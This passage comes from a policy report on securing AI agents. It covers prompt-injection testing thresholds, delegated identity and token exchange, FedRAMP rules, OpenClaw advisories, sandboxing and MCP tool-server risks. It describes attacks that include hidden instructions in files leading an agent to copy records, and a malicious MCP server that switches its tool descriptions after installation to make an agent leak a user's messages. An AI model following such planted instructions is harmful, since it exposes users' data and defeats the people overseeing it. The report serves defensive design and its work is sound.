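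The deployer also has to decide which sources count as untrusted, which tools one agent may combine, and how often an attack may succeed in testing before the agent is unfit for use. Guidance that encourages testing but sets no pass mark lets an operator test against old attacks, record an attack success rate near zero, and deploy the agent. CAISI has at least made better tests easier to run by publishing its improved version of AgentDojo.

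The evidence above supports a minimum test before deployment. The operator would plant hostile text in every place the agent reads, including its memory and tool results, using attacks written for that agent. It would make many attempts to trigger each harmful action, report how often the attacks succeed for each one separately, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. A small company could not do all of this itself, but it could ask its supplier for the results and run the scripted test of its own rules in an afternoon.

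A larger experiment could settle how far operators can trust training and filters by themselves. Independent testers who fully understand each defence would attack a complete agent with its real tools and filters. They would develop attacks on some tasks and measure their success on others, then give human and automated attackers ten times the budget, and later a hundred times. If the success rate levelled off at a very low figure, operators would have good reason to loosen some outside limits, beginning with those on actions they can undo.

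If more effort keeps producing new successes, a low attack success rate means only that nobody has tried hard enough. Current evidence suggests that it does. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, with no sign that people were running out of working attacks, and the newer Shade succeeded in scenarios where the old one had failed.

Testers would need about 30,000 failed attacks in a row to support a claim that fewer than one in 10,000 succeed, as large a sample as the one for the $50,000 procurement limit. They should also mix ordinary jobs into the same runs and count how many the agent completes, since an agent that refused to read any email would otherwise get a perfect score.

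## Whether existing identity systems can carry delegated authority

Fixed permissions can stop an agent that has followed a fraudster's instructions, but the software enforcing them needs information about whose job the agent is doing and what that job requires. Organisations already run identity systems, which sign in people and programs and control what each may access. These systems can handle delegated authority only if they separately track which agent is acting, for whom, and what it may currently do.

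### What a shared account hides

Suppose a council has 250 caseworkers, each responsible for 40 files. One AI agent helps all of them, so its role covers all 10,000 files. A caseworker asks it to find the date of the next review in one file.

The quickest way to connect the agent is through a *service account*, an account for software instead of a person. The council gives this account access to every file. When the agent requests the file the caseworker needs, the file system checks that the account is valid and has permission, then opens the file. It would also open a file on the caseworker's neighbour, which the caseworker has no right to see, if the caseworker had asked about that instead. The agent would then be a confused deputy (a trusted program misusing its authority for someone who lacks it), even though nobody had hidden instructions or stolen a password. The log would not show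 which of the 250 caseworkers had asked.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that a team sets up this way to meet a deadline. Two weeks later, auditors find contracts awarded without competition and changes to suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have to reconstruct events from chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs.

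Some people instead lend the agent their own login, so the log attributes the agent's actions to them. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) cites members' reports of private equity firms whose AI assistants use partners' credentials to examine planned mergers, and of insurers whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. If one of those decisions is wrong, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether the adjuster or the agent made it. The reports don't show how common the practice is. The foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards, considers separate identities for agents its most important recommendation.

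| Arrangement | Which agent? | For whom? | What may it do now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Only if no other program uses it | Unknown | Anything the account allows |
| A person's own login | Unknown | Known | Anything the person may do |
| The agent's own credential | Known | Unknown | Anything the agent's role allows |
| A credential naming both, limited to the task | Known | Known | What the task needs |

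### How the existing standards work

OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2012, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing a password. If a caseworker wants an app to read their work calendar, the app sends their browser to the council's authorisation server. The caseworker signs in there and approves a *scope*, a named permission such as "read calendar". The server returns a one-time code, and the app trades the code for an access token, a short piece of signed text. The app attaches the token to each request. The calendar checks the signature, the expiry time, the scope, and whether the server issued the token for use with the calendar.

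OAuth is already the primary method for authorising agents that use the Model Context Protocol, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). But an ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who holds it, including a thief. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) reduces this risk by making the sender prove that it also holds a secret key.

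*Workload identity* establishes which piece of software is running. The best-known framework for it is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. When the council's agent starts, a helper program on the same machine collects facts about it from the operating system, such as which software package it came from. The identity service compares these facts with a list the council's engineers have registered. If they match, it issues the agent a short-lived credential containing a name within the council's domain. The helper renews the credential before it expires, so nobody has to put a password in a settings file. The credential reliably identifies the agent but contains no information about the caseworker.

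*Token exchange*, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, can identify both the caseworker and the agent in a single token. The agent sends the authorisation server a *subject token* representing the caseworker and an *actor token* representing itself. It also names the target system and the permission it is requesting. The server checks both tokens, applies the council's rules and returns a new token whose subject claim identifies the caseworker and whose actor claim identifies the agent.

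The actor token is optional, however. If the agent sends only the caseworker's token, the server may return a token that names only the caseworker, and the file system again cannot distinguish the agent from the person. A council that wants both names in its logs has to configure the server to refuse requests without an actor token.

### One file out of 10,000

After the exchange, the council's agent could hold a token with these contents:

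- subject: the caseworker
- actor: the casework agent
- accepted by: the file system only
- permission: read one named file
- expiry: five minutes after issue

The permission should be the overlap between three sets:

effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task grant

The caseworker's rights as a user cover 40 files. The agent's ceiling, the most it may ever do for anyone, covers 10,000, and the task grant covers the one file the caseworker asked about. If a letter in that file contains hidden instructions to copy every record the agent can reach, the agent could expose 10,000 files through a shared service account, 40 if limited only by the caseworker's rights, and one if limited to files that all three permissions cover.

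The overlap between the caseworker's permissions and the agent's also limits actions. If the caseworker may edit files but the agent may only read them, the agent cannot edit them on the caseworker's behalf. If the caseworker asks about a neighbour's file, which the caseworker has no permission to see, the server must refuse, even if the agent's wider role covers that file. With a shared account, the server would wrongly grant access based on that role.

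Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for this, because a scope such as "read case files" usually covers all of them. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request a specific action on one record. As with the billing agent, software still has to determine which record the task needs. If the caseworker opens a file and clicks a button to ask the agent about it, ordinary software can supply the file number before the model runs. If the caseworker types a surname and the model picks the file, an attacker who manipulates the model can change which file it picks. The council could ask the caseworker to confirm the file, or accept that the agent can reach all 40.

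Determining what an agent may access is harder when it serves several people at once, which South treats as a separate use case in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. Suppose two caseworkers share a chat with an agent and each may open 40 files, but only five files appear on both lists. If the agent uses every file that either person may open, its answers can reveal one caseworker's files to the other. To prevent this, the agent should use only the five shared files for answers that both will read.

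### Passing the grant to a second agent

Suppose the review date is in a letter written in Polish, so the casework agent asks a translation agent for help. The file contains 60 documents, but the translation agent needs only the letter.

The casework agent first gets a token that only the translation agent accepts and that covers only the letter. The translation agent then exchanges that token, together with its own credential, for one that the file system accepts. The new token still has the caseworker as its subject, but the translation agent is now the actor, and a claim nested inside the actor claim records the casework agent as the previous actor. The permission now covers one document instead of 60, and the new token should expire no later than the token it replaces.

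RFC 8693 supports this sequence but does not guarantee it. The authorisation server decides how much authority to put in the new token, and the standard does not require it to grant less than before. A badly configured server could issue the translation agent a validly signed token for the whole file. The file system would not catch the mistake by looking at the chain, because the standard requires it to base its decision only on the main claims and the current actor, with earlier actors listed for information. The council therefore needs a rule on the server that no exchange may add permissions or extend the time allowed.

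The OpenID Foundation warns that after several handovers, the last service may receive only the final agent's name, and that current token formats don't represent the history cleanly. Nested actor claims can preserve the names if every server fills them in, but they don't record what each agent was allowed to do. An investigator could see that the casework agent came first without knowing whether it had permission to pass on the letter. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry this kind of context through a chain of people and agents.

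Under strict narrowing, an agent can pass on only the authority it holds. In the hospital example, the coordinating agent would therefore need access to pharmacy records and insurers' portals just to delegate work on them, which would make it the most valuable agent to attack. The hospital could avoid this by issuing a separate grant to each sub-agent directly from the clinician's request. The coordinator could then start the pharmacy agent's work without being able to open pharmacy records. This takes more planning, because somebody has to know at the outset which sub-agents the job will involve.

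### Expiry, revocation and retirement

A short expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. The OpenID Foundation's members have seen organisations store agent tokens that last four months, and the foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most operations. At one request per second, a thief could make 300 requests with a five-minute token and about ten million with a four-month one.

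Short-lived tokens also make the authorisation server recheck the caseworker's rights at each renewal. If a manager moves the file to another caseworker at noon, the first caseworker's rights drop to 39 files, and the server should refuse the agent's next renewal. Jobs that continue overnight are harder, because the caseworker isn't there to sign in again. The server can store a grant for the job with its own end date, such as Friday evening, and issue short-lived tokens under it until then.

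Staff sometimes need to cancel access before a token expires. Many systems check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it. This is fast, but they continue to accept a cancelled token until it expires. Systems can instead check every request with the server, but this adds some delay and stops work whenever the server is down. A sensible compromise would be to check with the server only before actions that staff cannot easily undo.

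Delegation makes cancellation harder. Under RFC 8693, cancelling the casework agent's token does not automatically cancel tokens that other agents obtained from it, so the translation agent could keep working. To stop the whole chain, the council needs a record of each grant that lists the person who granted the authority, the agent that received it, the permission, the expiry time and the earlier grant it came from. If every token carried an identifier for the original grant, staff could cancel that grant and every system could reject all tokens issued under it. Investigators could use the same record to trace a harmful action back to a person.

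When the council retires the agent, staff should revoke its credentials, accounts and tool registrations, as the Irish guidance advises. They should also:

- stop the authorisation server from issuing it new tokens
- cancel its stored grants, including any that the record shows it passed to other agents
- remove it from the rules of other agents that trust it
- try each old credential and confirm that it fails

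Booth and colleagues suggest that the SCIM standard (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) could create, update and revoke agents' identities across systems. SCIM can remove an account from every connected system at once, but it can't remove an access key that someone has copied into a settings file. NIST says in its August post that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in such files and in logs. The council therefore has to list an agent's credentials as it creates them. It should also never give an old agent's name to a new one, because any rule that staff forgot to delete would then apply to the new agent.

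### What NIST has published

NIST began its work on agent identity with a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. Booth and colleagues took comments on the paper from 5 February to 2 April 2026. They asked how organisations should identify agents, manage their keys, prove their authority for a particular action and link their actions to a person's approval. They also asked how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

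The paper proposes a project that would apply existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM, to agents inside organisations. It gives three possible uses: office work, security analysis and software development. The project would produce a practice guide based on working examples in NIST's laboratories. Booth and colleagues left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, which makes the project manageable but excludes one of the hardest cases.

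One of their questions was whether an agent's identity details should last only for a task or stay fixed. Commenters and industry groups differ. SpruceID, which sells identity software, recommended to NIST that agents have a lasting identity, short-lived permissions for each task, and a chain leading back to a legally responsible person. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) favours short-lived agent identities. A council could get most of the benefit of both by giving an agent a permanent name and a credential that lasts an hour. Investigators could search a year of logs for the name, and a stolen credential would soon stop working.

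In its August post, which draws on the comments, NIST criticises five habits: sharing credentials, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under local user accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. It mainly argues that organisations are repeating old mistakes and that established standards give them a starting point, though it concedes that the standards will have to evolve. Consumer agents are a particular weakness because a business can hardly tell an agent from the customer whose password it uses.

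On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. They cover single sign-on, links between organisations' identity systems, and software that connects to other software. The guidelines aren't specific to agents, but a stolen agent token is dangerous for the same reasons as any other token.

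NIST moved from common mistakes to design principles on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The larger project has advanced slowly. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis, but the centre has still not decided whether to build a demonstration. NIST therefore has no tested design for agencies to copy yet.

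### Whether profiles of existing standards are enough

A *profile* is a document that fixes the options in a standard for one kind of use. A profile of token exchange for agents could make the actor token compulsory, forbid any exchange that adds permissions, and set a maximum token lifetime. People who think such a profile is enough can point out that most of the problems are old. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, makes this point about the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, where several groups discussed agents. She writes that Internet engineers have worked on delegation, accountability and privacy for decades, and that agents raise the same unresolved problems at greater speed and scale.

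Others want new identity systems. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that OAuth and similar protocols are still useful for single agents or for people dealing directly with an agent, but profoundly insufficient for systems of many interacting agents. One reader commented on NIST's August post that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

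Both sides have commercial interests. The OpenID Foundation maintains some of the standards it wants people to use, and several of the readers who told NIST that more was needed were promoting their own products.

Engineers have not settled on one approach. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals, both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. An IETF group is also working on an AI Identity Management System. Forkast's *What is agent identity* reported in mid-2026 that nobody had yet ratified a single standard for agent identity.

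#### Limits on purpose

A caseworker is allowed to read a family's file to arrange a visit, but not out of curiosity. An access token can state this purpose, but the file system cannot check it, because an agent would send the same request for either reason. The agent's own account of its purpose is also poor evidence, since a hidden instruction that changes the agent's actions can also change its account.

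The council can enforce a purpose only by turning it into limits that software can check. Arranging a visit requires the family's address and the caseworker's calendar but not medical notes. The agent needs to message only the family and the caseworker, and its permission can end when the visit is booked. A dishonest caseworker could still invent a visit, as they could without an agent.

Organisations write such limits in policy languages, of which XACML, Rego and Cedar are common examples. NIST is also considering Next Generation Access Control, which represents people, records and rules as a connected graph. A newer specification called AuthZEN gives applications a standard way to query an outside policy engine about whether to allow an action. The engine can apply the same rule to every agent, whatever model the agent uses.

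*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) argues that XACML, Rego and Cedar cover too little of what organisations need. These languages can express that an agent may read a regulated record, but they do not manage duties that follow from the reading, such as logging it within 60 seconds. The paper also calls for rules about which authority prevails when policies conflict, and for categories that extend automatically, so that a ban on reading protected health information would cover a new type of cancer record without anyone editing the ban. The criticism is slightly unfair to XACML, which can attach a duty to an access decision, though it doesn't track whether anyone carries the duty out.

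The AgenticRei prototype intercepts each action and reduces it to an actor, a requested operation and a resource. A logic engine outside the model then permits or blocks it. In early measurements on one machine, the check took less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run before every tool call. If the engine fails, the action does not go ahead. The design enforces duties less strictly than bans, because it only prompts the agent to fulfil a duty and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline, by which time harm may already have occurred. The measurements are good evidence that the rules can run quickly, but because the prototype simulates credential checks, it is much weaker evidence that they would work between real organisations.

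A better policy language would help with purpose limits more than a new identity protocol would, and an organisation can add one without replacing OAuth. A new protocol would do little because it could not reveal motives either.

#### Delegation across organisations

Suppose the council's agent asks a hospital's agent when a patient will go home. The hospital has to decide whether to trust the council's authorisation server, whether the token is genuine, and whether this caseworker handles this patient. Existing formats can carry all this information. But only the council's records show who handles the patient, so the hospital has to take the council's word for it.

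Two organisations usually solve this by exchanging keys and agreeing on rules. That works for a council and its local hospital, but 300 organisations that all dealt with each other would need 44,850 agreements. The OpenID Foundation reports that many agent deployments still depend on manual lists and unsigned information about other parties. It recommends a system in which bodies that everyone trusts vouch for members through signed records, and offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as an example. The 300 organisations would then need only 300 enrolments. A technical standard cannot settle who should run the trusted body, which organisations it should admit or when it should expel members for misbehaving.

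The US official Doug Cossa said that the US government has no unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Privacy is also a problem, and Flanagan asks what identifying agents means for the people behind them. A full delegation chain would give the hospital the caseworker's name and perhaps reveal which social services a family uses. The council could send a code instead of the name and keep a private record of whose code it is, so the hospital could report a problem without learning who made the request. This would protect the caseworker but make the hospital more dependent on the council's records.

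Existing standards therefore pass only part of this test. They can carry a grant of authority between organisations that already trust each other, but the OpenID Foundation says they only partly address the problems that arise when agents cross organisational boundaries.

#### Agents that change after authorisation

An agent can keep its authority after its behavior changes. If the casework agent saved a false rule from a letter to its memory, like the earlier agent that paid a false invoice, SPIFFE would still issue it the same credential the next morning. The OpenID Foundation notes that two agents with the same model can behave very differently in different contexts, and that no standard way exists to represent the difference.

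Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that every grant should have a fixed *effect ceiling* and *transition envelope* from the moment the user gives it. The ceiling is the most the agent may ever do under the grant, and the envelope lists the kinds of change the grant can survive. Software outside the agent monitors both. It may reduce the agent's active authority at any time and increase it when evidence justifies doing so, but any proposed authority beyond the ceiling is excluded.

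A change outside the envelope suspends the grant even if the agent's next action would be harmless. Zhang and Zhang describe six classes of change that can make a grant out of date, including a new model or memory, a new tool, a new sub-agent and a new phase of the task. A new phase is easy to miss because the agent itself stays the same. When the casework agent moves from drafting a letter to sending it, for example, a mistake now has consequences outside the council.

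An agent's good record should not raise the limit on its authority. The agent often produces the evidence itself, for example by running its own tests, so an attacker who controls the agent can fake good results. A good record can justify letting the agent use more of the authority a person has already approved, but any authority beyond that needs a person's approval.

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change can take an agent beyond the ceilings its users have set, provided that every protected action passes through a software monitor, the monitor correctly judges the most each action can do, no delegation adds authority, and the agent cannot tamper with the monitor. A tool that secretly does more than its description says would break the second condition. The operator must still choose an envelope. The council would miss the false rule if it ignored memory, but suspending grants after every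 new memory would leave caseworkers constantly renewing them.

Existing standards are weakest at handling changes to an agent after it has been given authority. A token could carry a version number for the agent's model, tools and instructions, and the server that issued it could refuse to renew it after a change, but organisations have no common list of which changes matter. The lack of a list is a reason for new standards, but it doesn't show that OAuth needs replacing, because the server could apply the list each time it issued a token.

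### Demonstrations that would settle the matter

A strict profile of existing standards looks sufficient for most agents inside a single organisation, but this should be tested. A laboratory could build the council's system from at least two companies' ordinary products, using only settings that the profile allows. Testers would replace the model with a script that requests all 10,000 files for each task. The system passes if the script opens exactly one file and the translation agent can open only the letter. The testers would then cancel the original grant and measure how long each agent's access lasts, retire both agents, and try every credential that either had held.

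To test delegation between organisations, the testers would need two organisations that use different suppliers and have no direct agreement. The receiving organisation should reject a token from an unknown issuer, a delegation chain with a missing agent, and a grant that has become broader along the chain. It should also stop work promptly when the sender cancels a grant. To test how the system handles changes to an agent, the testers would alter the agent's memory, model, tools and task phase while a grant was active. They would count the dangerous changes the system missed and the harmless changes that interrupted work.

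If ordinary products pass with only a shared profile, governments can write that profile into their guidance. If each supplier has to invent its own claims or messages to pass, governments can see from those additions where a new standard is needed. The NCCoE is well placed to run these tests because it builds examples from commercial products, but its proposed first project covers only agents that an organisation can control. Either another body would have to test the exchange between the council and the hospital, or NIST would have to widen the project's scope.

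## Whether the same controls work in the cloud, on endpoints and in-house

An organisation can apply a control only to the parts of an agent that it runs or has authority over, and those parts depend on where the agent runs. Suppose a federal agency that issues fishing permits wants an agent to read emailed requests from permit holders and update the permit register. The agency could buy the agent as a cloud service, or build one and run it on its own servers. A permit officer could also install one on a laptop. The agent does the same job in each case, but different people can inspect, limit and stop it.

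| | Cloud service | Officer's laptop | In-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider chooses it and can replace it | Officer or the agent's maker chooses it | Agency chooses it and can keep one version |
| Credentials | Agency grants them, provider stores them | Agent uses the officer's files, keys and open sessions | Agency issues and stores them |
| Isolation | Provider separates its customers from each other | Officer, unless IT staff impose it | Agency |
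| Logs | Provider records the agent's steps and decides what to show | A local file that the officer or the agent may be able to delete | Agency |
| Updates | Provider | Officer or the agent's maker | Agency |
| Shutdown | Provider can stop the service, agency can cancel its access | Officer can close it, IT staff can disconnect the laptop | Agency |

Real deployments mix these columns, since a laptop agent usually relies on a model in the cloud.

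The agency runs the permit register in all three cases, so limits it sets there apply wherever the agent runs. The register could keep the old version of every record, cap the number of changes one account can make in an hour, and ask an officer to confirm any change of owner. If an agent controls the officer's screen, it could click the confirmation button itself, so the officer would have to confirm on a separate device, such as a phone. Limits in the register don't protect the officer's mailbox.

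### Cloud services

Cloud providers and their customers divide security under what is called *shared responsibility*. The provider secures the data centre and the service, and the customer decides who may use the service and what to connect to it. Agents make this division harder to apply because many of their failures involve both sides. If hidden text in an email makes an agency's agent transfer a permit, the provider supplied the model that followed the text, but the agency gave the agent permission to write to the permit register. Unless the contract assigns responsibility, each can blame the other.

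An agency may also acquire an agent without buying one, when a supplier adds it to software the agency already uses, such as its case-management system. Because there is no new purchase, the procurement staff who would normally ask about security never see it. The supplier may also send the agency's text to another company's model.

#### What FedRAMP asks of agents

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services that handle unclassified federal information so that agencies can reuse one assessment. Its certifications range from Class A, which gives the least assurance, to Class D. Its newer process, 20x, relies mainly on measured results, while the older one relies mainly on written plans. According to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026), the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a full Class C certification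 under 20x. ChatGPT holds a pilot Class C certification, Google's Gemini for Government holds a pilot Class B certification, and Anthropic has begun the process.

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) sets out outcomes that cloud providers have to demonstrate. The indicators for accounts, logs, inventories and suppliers do not mention AI agents, but several apply to them. One requires that "all user and non-user accounts and services" have only the privileges they need, and only when they need them. On 13 October FedRAMP linked this indicator to AC-6(8), the control that could stop an agent from having higher privileges than the person using it. Other indicators require automatic inventories and central, tamper-resistant logs.

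However, these indicators describe the provider's own service. An assessor could confirm that the agent has narrow access inside that service without checking the permit register, where the agency may have let the agent change every record.

FedRAMP's fast track for AI has a similar gap, because its criteria don't cover what an agent may do. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) cover conversational AI services that offer single sign-on and role-based access and keep customers' data separate, which are reasonable requirements for a chatbot. As of mid-November, the changelog in FedRAMP (2026) listed no rule or consultation specifically on AI agents.

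FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) has the most relevant rules for agents. A provider must tell its customers at least 30 business days before adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way. This should cover turning a chat assistant into an agent that edits records, and it gives the agency about six weeks to decide whether to allow the agent. The provider does not normally need the agency's approval, so the agency should make sure it can turn the feature off.

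Adding a model to an approved AI service counts as a smaller change under these rules if it does not expose federal data to new services. The provider then has 10 business days after the change to tell customers. If the new model becomes the default and the permit agent handles 200 requests a day, the agent could process 2,000 requests with the new model before the agency learns of the change.

Agencies receive new models inside services they already use. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that the GPT-5.6 models reached agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was already authorised. This was weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. Late notice of a new model is tolerable for a chatbot because a person reads each answer before acting on it. If an agent writes to official records, the agency should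 insist on keeping the old model until it has repeated its tests on the new one.

FedRAMP gives agencies some help in finding out whose model a product uses. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to explain why it uses each outside resource that may affect federal data, and how it limits the risk. Since 2 November, FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed these resources for each product and shown which ones have their own certification. Staff at the fishing agency could check the entry for their case-management software and discover a model supplier they had never dealt with.

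Access to logs depends more on the contract. FedRAMP (2026) counts whatever an agency supplies to a service as federal customer data, but not the telemetry and metadata that the provider generates. A permit holder's email is clearly the agency's data, but the provider's list of the agent's tool calls may well count as telemetry, so the agency should write access to that list into its contract. Under FedRAMP's definitions, output from generative AI is also not a factual record of a system's state. If the agent reports that it changed one permit, somebody still has to check the register to find out whether it changed others.

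### Approving each agent or the platform beneath it

Staff can now build agents much faster than security teams can assess them. Reviewing each of the Defense Department's 100,000 or more agents for one hour would take about 50 people a full year, and an hour is not long enough to test an agent properly.

The alternative is to approve a common platform. FedRAMP's guidance on scope gives the example of one that the Department of Agriculture already runs for ordinary applications. The department handles security services, patching and administration, and agencies that put applications on the platform inherit the approved controls. A platform for agents could issue their credentials, isolate them from each other, keep their logs and provide a way to stop them, and assessors would check these functions once.

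But approval of the platform is little evidence that a particular agent is safe. One agent might answer questions about fishing seasons while another on the same platform cancels permits. A flaw in the platform could also affect every agent on it, as could a flaw in a government-wide governance layer.

An agency can get most of the benefit of both approaches by approving the platform with limits on what its agents may do. For example, agents might be allowed to read what their user can read and to draft text, but not to send messages or change official records. Anyone could create an agent within those limits by registering it and naming an owner, while an agent that needed more permissions would get its own review. The platform's software has to enforce the limits, because staff who build agents in their spare time will not always know when they have exceeded them. The permit agent would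 need a review because it writes to the register, but assessors could concentrate on that access and rely on earlier checks for the rest.

In November, FedRAMP announced a pilot of Class G, a new certification class for shared cloud services that the government itself provides. Comply Defense's *FedRAMP Class G*, a guide for agency security teams, gives 2027 as the expected date of the pilot, with a warning that the rules may change before then. Class G is not specifically for AI agents, but an agency that hosts them for other agencies could presumably apply.

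### Agents on staff laptops

A laptop's operating system mostly gives a program the same access as the user who started it, so an agent that the permit officer starts can open most of the officer's files without a password. Some systems require the user's approval before a program reads certain folders, but an officer who wants the agent to work with those folders will give it.

A coding agent runs commands with the developer's permissions, so it can read any passwords and keys the developer has left in settings files. Websites store *session cookies*, small pieces of data, in the browser once a user has signed in. A browser agent working in an officer's browser sends the officer's cookies with each request, so it does not need any password or security key the officer used to sign in. A desktop agent can use any program that is open.

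The permit register cannot reliably distinguish an agent's requests from the officer's, because both come from the officer's usual laptop with a valid cookie. A credential naming both the person and the agent would solve this, but an agent that already has the officer's session does not need to request one.

#### Government warnings about OpenClaw

Most of the 2026 advisories on local agents concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that developers and IT workers were adopting such agents quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* points out that individuals can use it to create agents without oversight from IT staff.

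In March, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw combined weak default settings with extensive system permissions. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), from Thailand's equivalent team, passed on the warning that an attacker who manipulated the agent could compromise the device and expose passwords and business data. According to The Hacker News (2026), CNCERT advised users to:

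- keep the agent's management port off the internet
- run the agent in a container
- avoid storing passwords and keys as plain text
- install add-ons, called skills, only from trusted sources
- turn off automatic updates for skills but keep the agent itself up to date

The last item is a sensible compromise. A skill update can change what the agent does, so someone should review it first, but delaying updates to the agent itself leaves known flaws open. However, many of the people who most need this advice are the least likely to follow it. An officer who installed OpenClaw to save time, for example, is unlikely to review skill updates.

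Governments differ on whether to allow OpenClaw. The Hacker News cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese authorities had moved to restrict its use on office computers in government agencies and state-run companies. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* warns of significant risks in business use without banning the software, and advises organisations to prepare for a full system reset and the replacement of every credential. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) acknowledges productivity benefits and refers readers to an IMDA case study on deploying the agent responsibly.

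A ban works only if the agency can detect violations, for instance with management software that blocks unapproved programs. Staff also have less reason to evade the ban if the agency offers them an approved agent that is already isolated and logged.

FedRAMP excludes software that agencies install on their own systems unless the provider shares responsibility for running it. But its scope guidance covers AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot when an agency uses them on private code. An agency could therefore use a certified cloud model through an installed program that no FedRAMP assessor has examined, even though that program is the part with access to the user's laptop.

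#### Containers and virtual machines

A *container* is a group of programs that the operating system's core, the kernel, isolates from the rest of the computer. The programs can see only the files and connections the operator gives them, but they share the machine's kernel, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to break out and reach the officer's files.

A *virtual machine* simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine. Hypervisors have had serious flaws too, but they usually expose much less to attack than a full kernel does.

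Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, so containers suit short tasks with a fixed set of tools. A virtual machine is the better choice for an agent that runs code it has written or downloaded, because an attacker may have influenced that code. On many Windows and Mac laptops, common container products run Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so the difference is smaller. Those containers typically share one virtual machine, though, so an attacker who escapes one container may reach the others.

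CNCERT recommends a container, and ThaiCERT accepts either. The choice matters less than what the operator lets the agent reach. If the officer shares a whole documents folder so that the agent can find old forms, the agent can delete everything in that folder without escaping its isolation. Isolation does not protect the permit register either, because an agent that holds the officer's session cookie can still change the same records.

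It would be safer to give the agent an empty folder, one request at a time, and a credential for the relevant permit. The agent could no longer search old correspondence for context, so some officers would want to share more with it. IT staff should therefore set the limits, not the officers who benefit from loosening them.

### Agents that an agency builds or hosts

FedRAMP does not cover a system that one agency runs only for its own operations. If the system runs on rented cloud servers, FedRAMP covers the underlying cloud service but not the system itself. The fishing agency would have to assess an in-house agent itself under FISMA. The agency might still use a certified model, since OpenAI encourages agencies to build its models into their own case-management tools. The certification would cover the model service but not the case-management tool, where the agency decides what the agent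 may change.

#### Secure development and inventories

SP 800-218A, NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development for generative AI, is for those who produce models, build systems on them or acquire those systems. Most of its advice is about securing the model, for example by protecting its weights and checking training data for tampering. The fishing agency would need this advice if it trained a model further on old permit requests, because a fraudster could have planted misleading examples among them. But the publication doesn't cover deployment or operation, so the agency would need other guidance on the agent's permissions in the live register.

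Developers also need to know what their agent contains. A *software bill of materials* lists a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in one, staff can look up which systems use it. For an agent, the list should also include anything else that can change its behaviour: the model's version, the standing instructions, any stored memory and every tool it can call.

An agency also needs an inventory of its agents that lists each one's owner and the records it can reach. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky writes that most agencies cannot yet meet the joint guidance's requirement to know exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access. Kovalsky works for Netskope, a security company with an interest in making that claim. But FedRAMP's records have gaps too. Will quotes FedRAMP as admitting that it lacks the data to show how widely agencies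 use products with pilot certifications.

#### Tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server offers tools, such as one that looks up a permit, and runs them when the agent's software calls them. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concludes that the protocol has spread faster than its security has developed. Authentication is optional, and many servers omit it. Many also log very little. After users approve a server, it can often change its capabilities without further approval.

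In a demonstration NSA describes, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a separate malicious server. The model reads tool descriptions when it chooses a tool, and the malicious server's descriptions manipulated the agent into exposing the user's messages. The malicious server did not need access to WhatsApp because the agent already had it. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use, so a reviewer who checked only at installation would have approved it.

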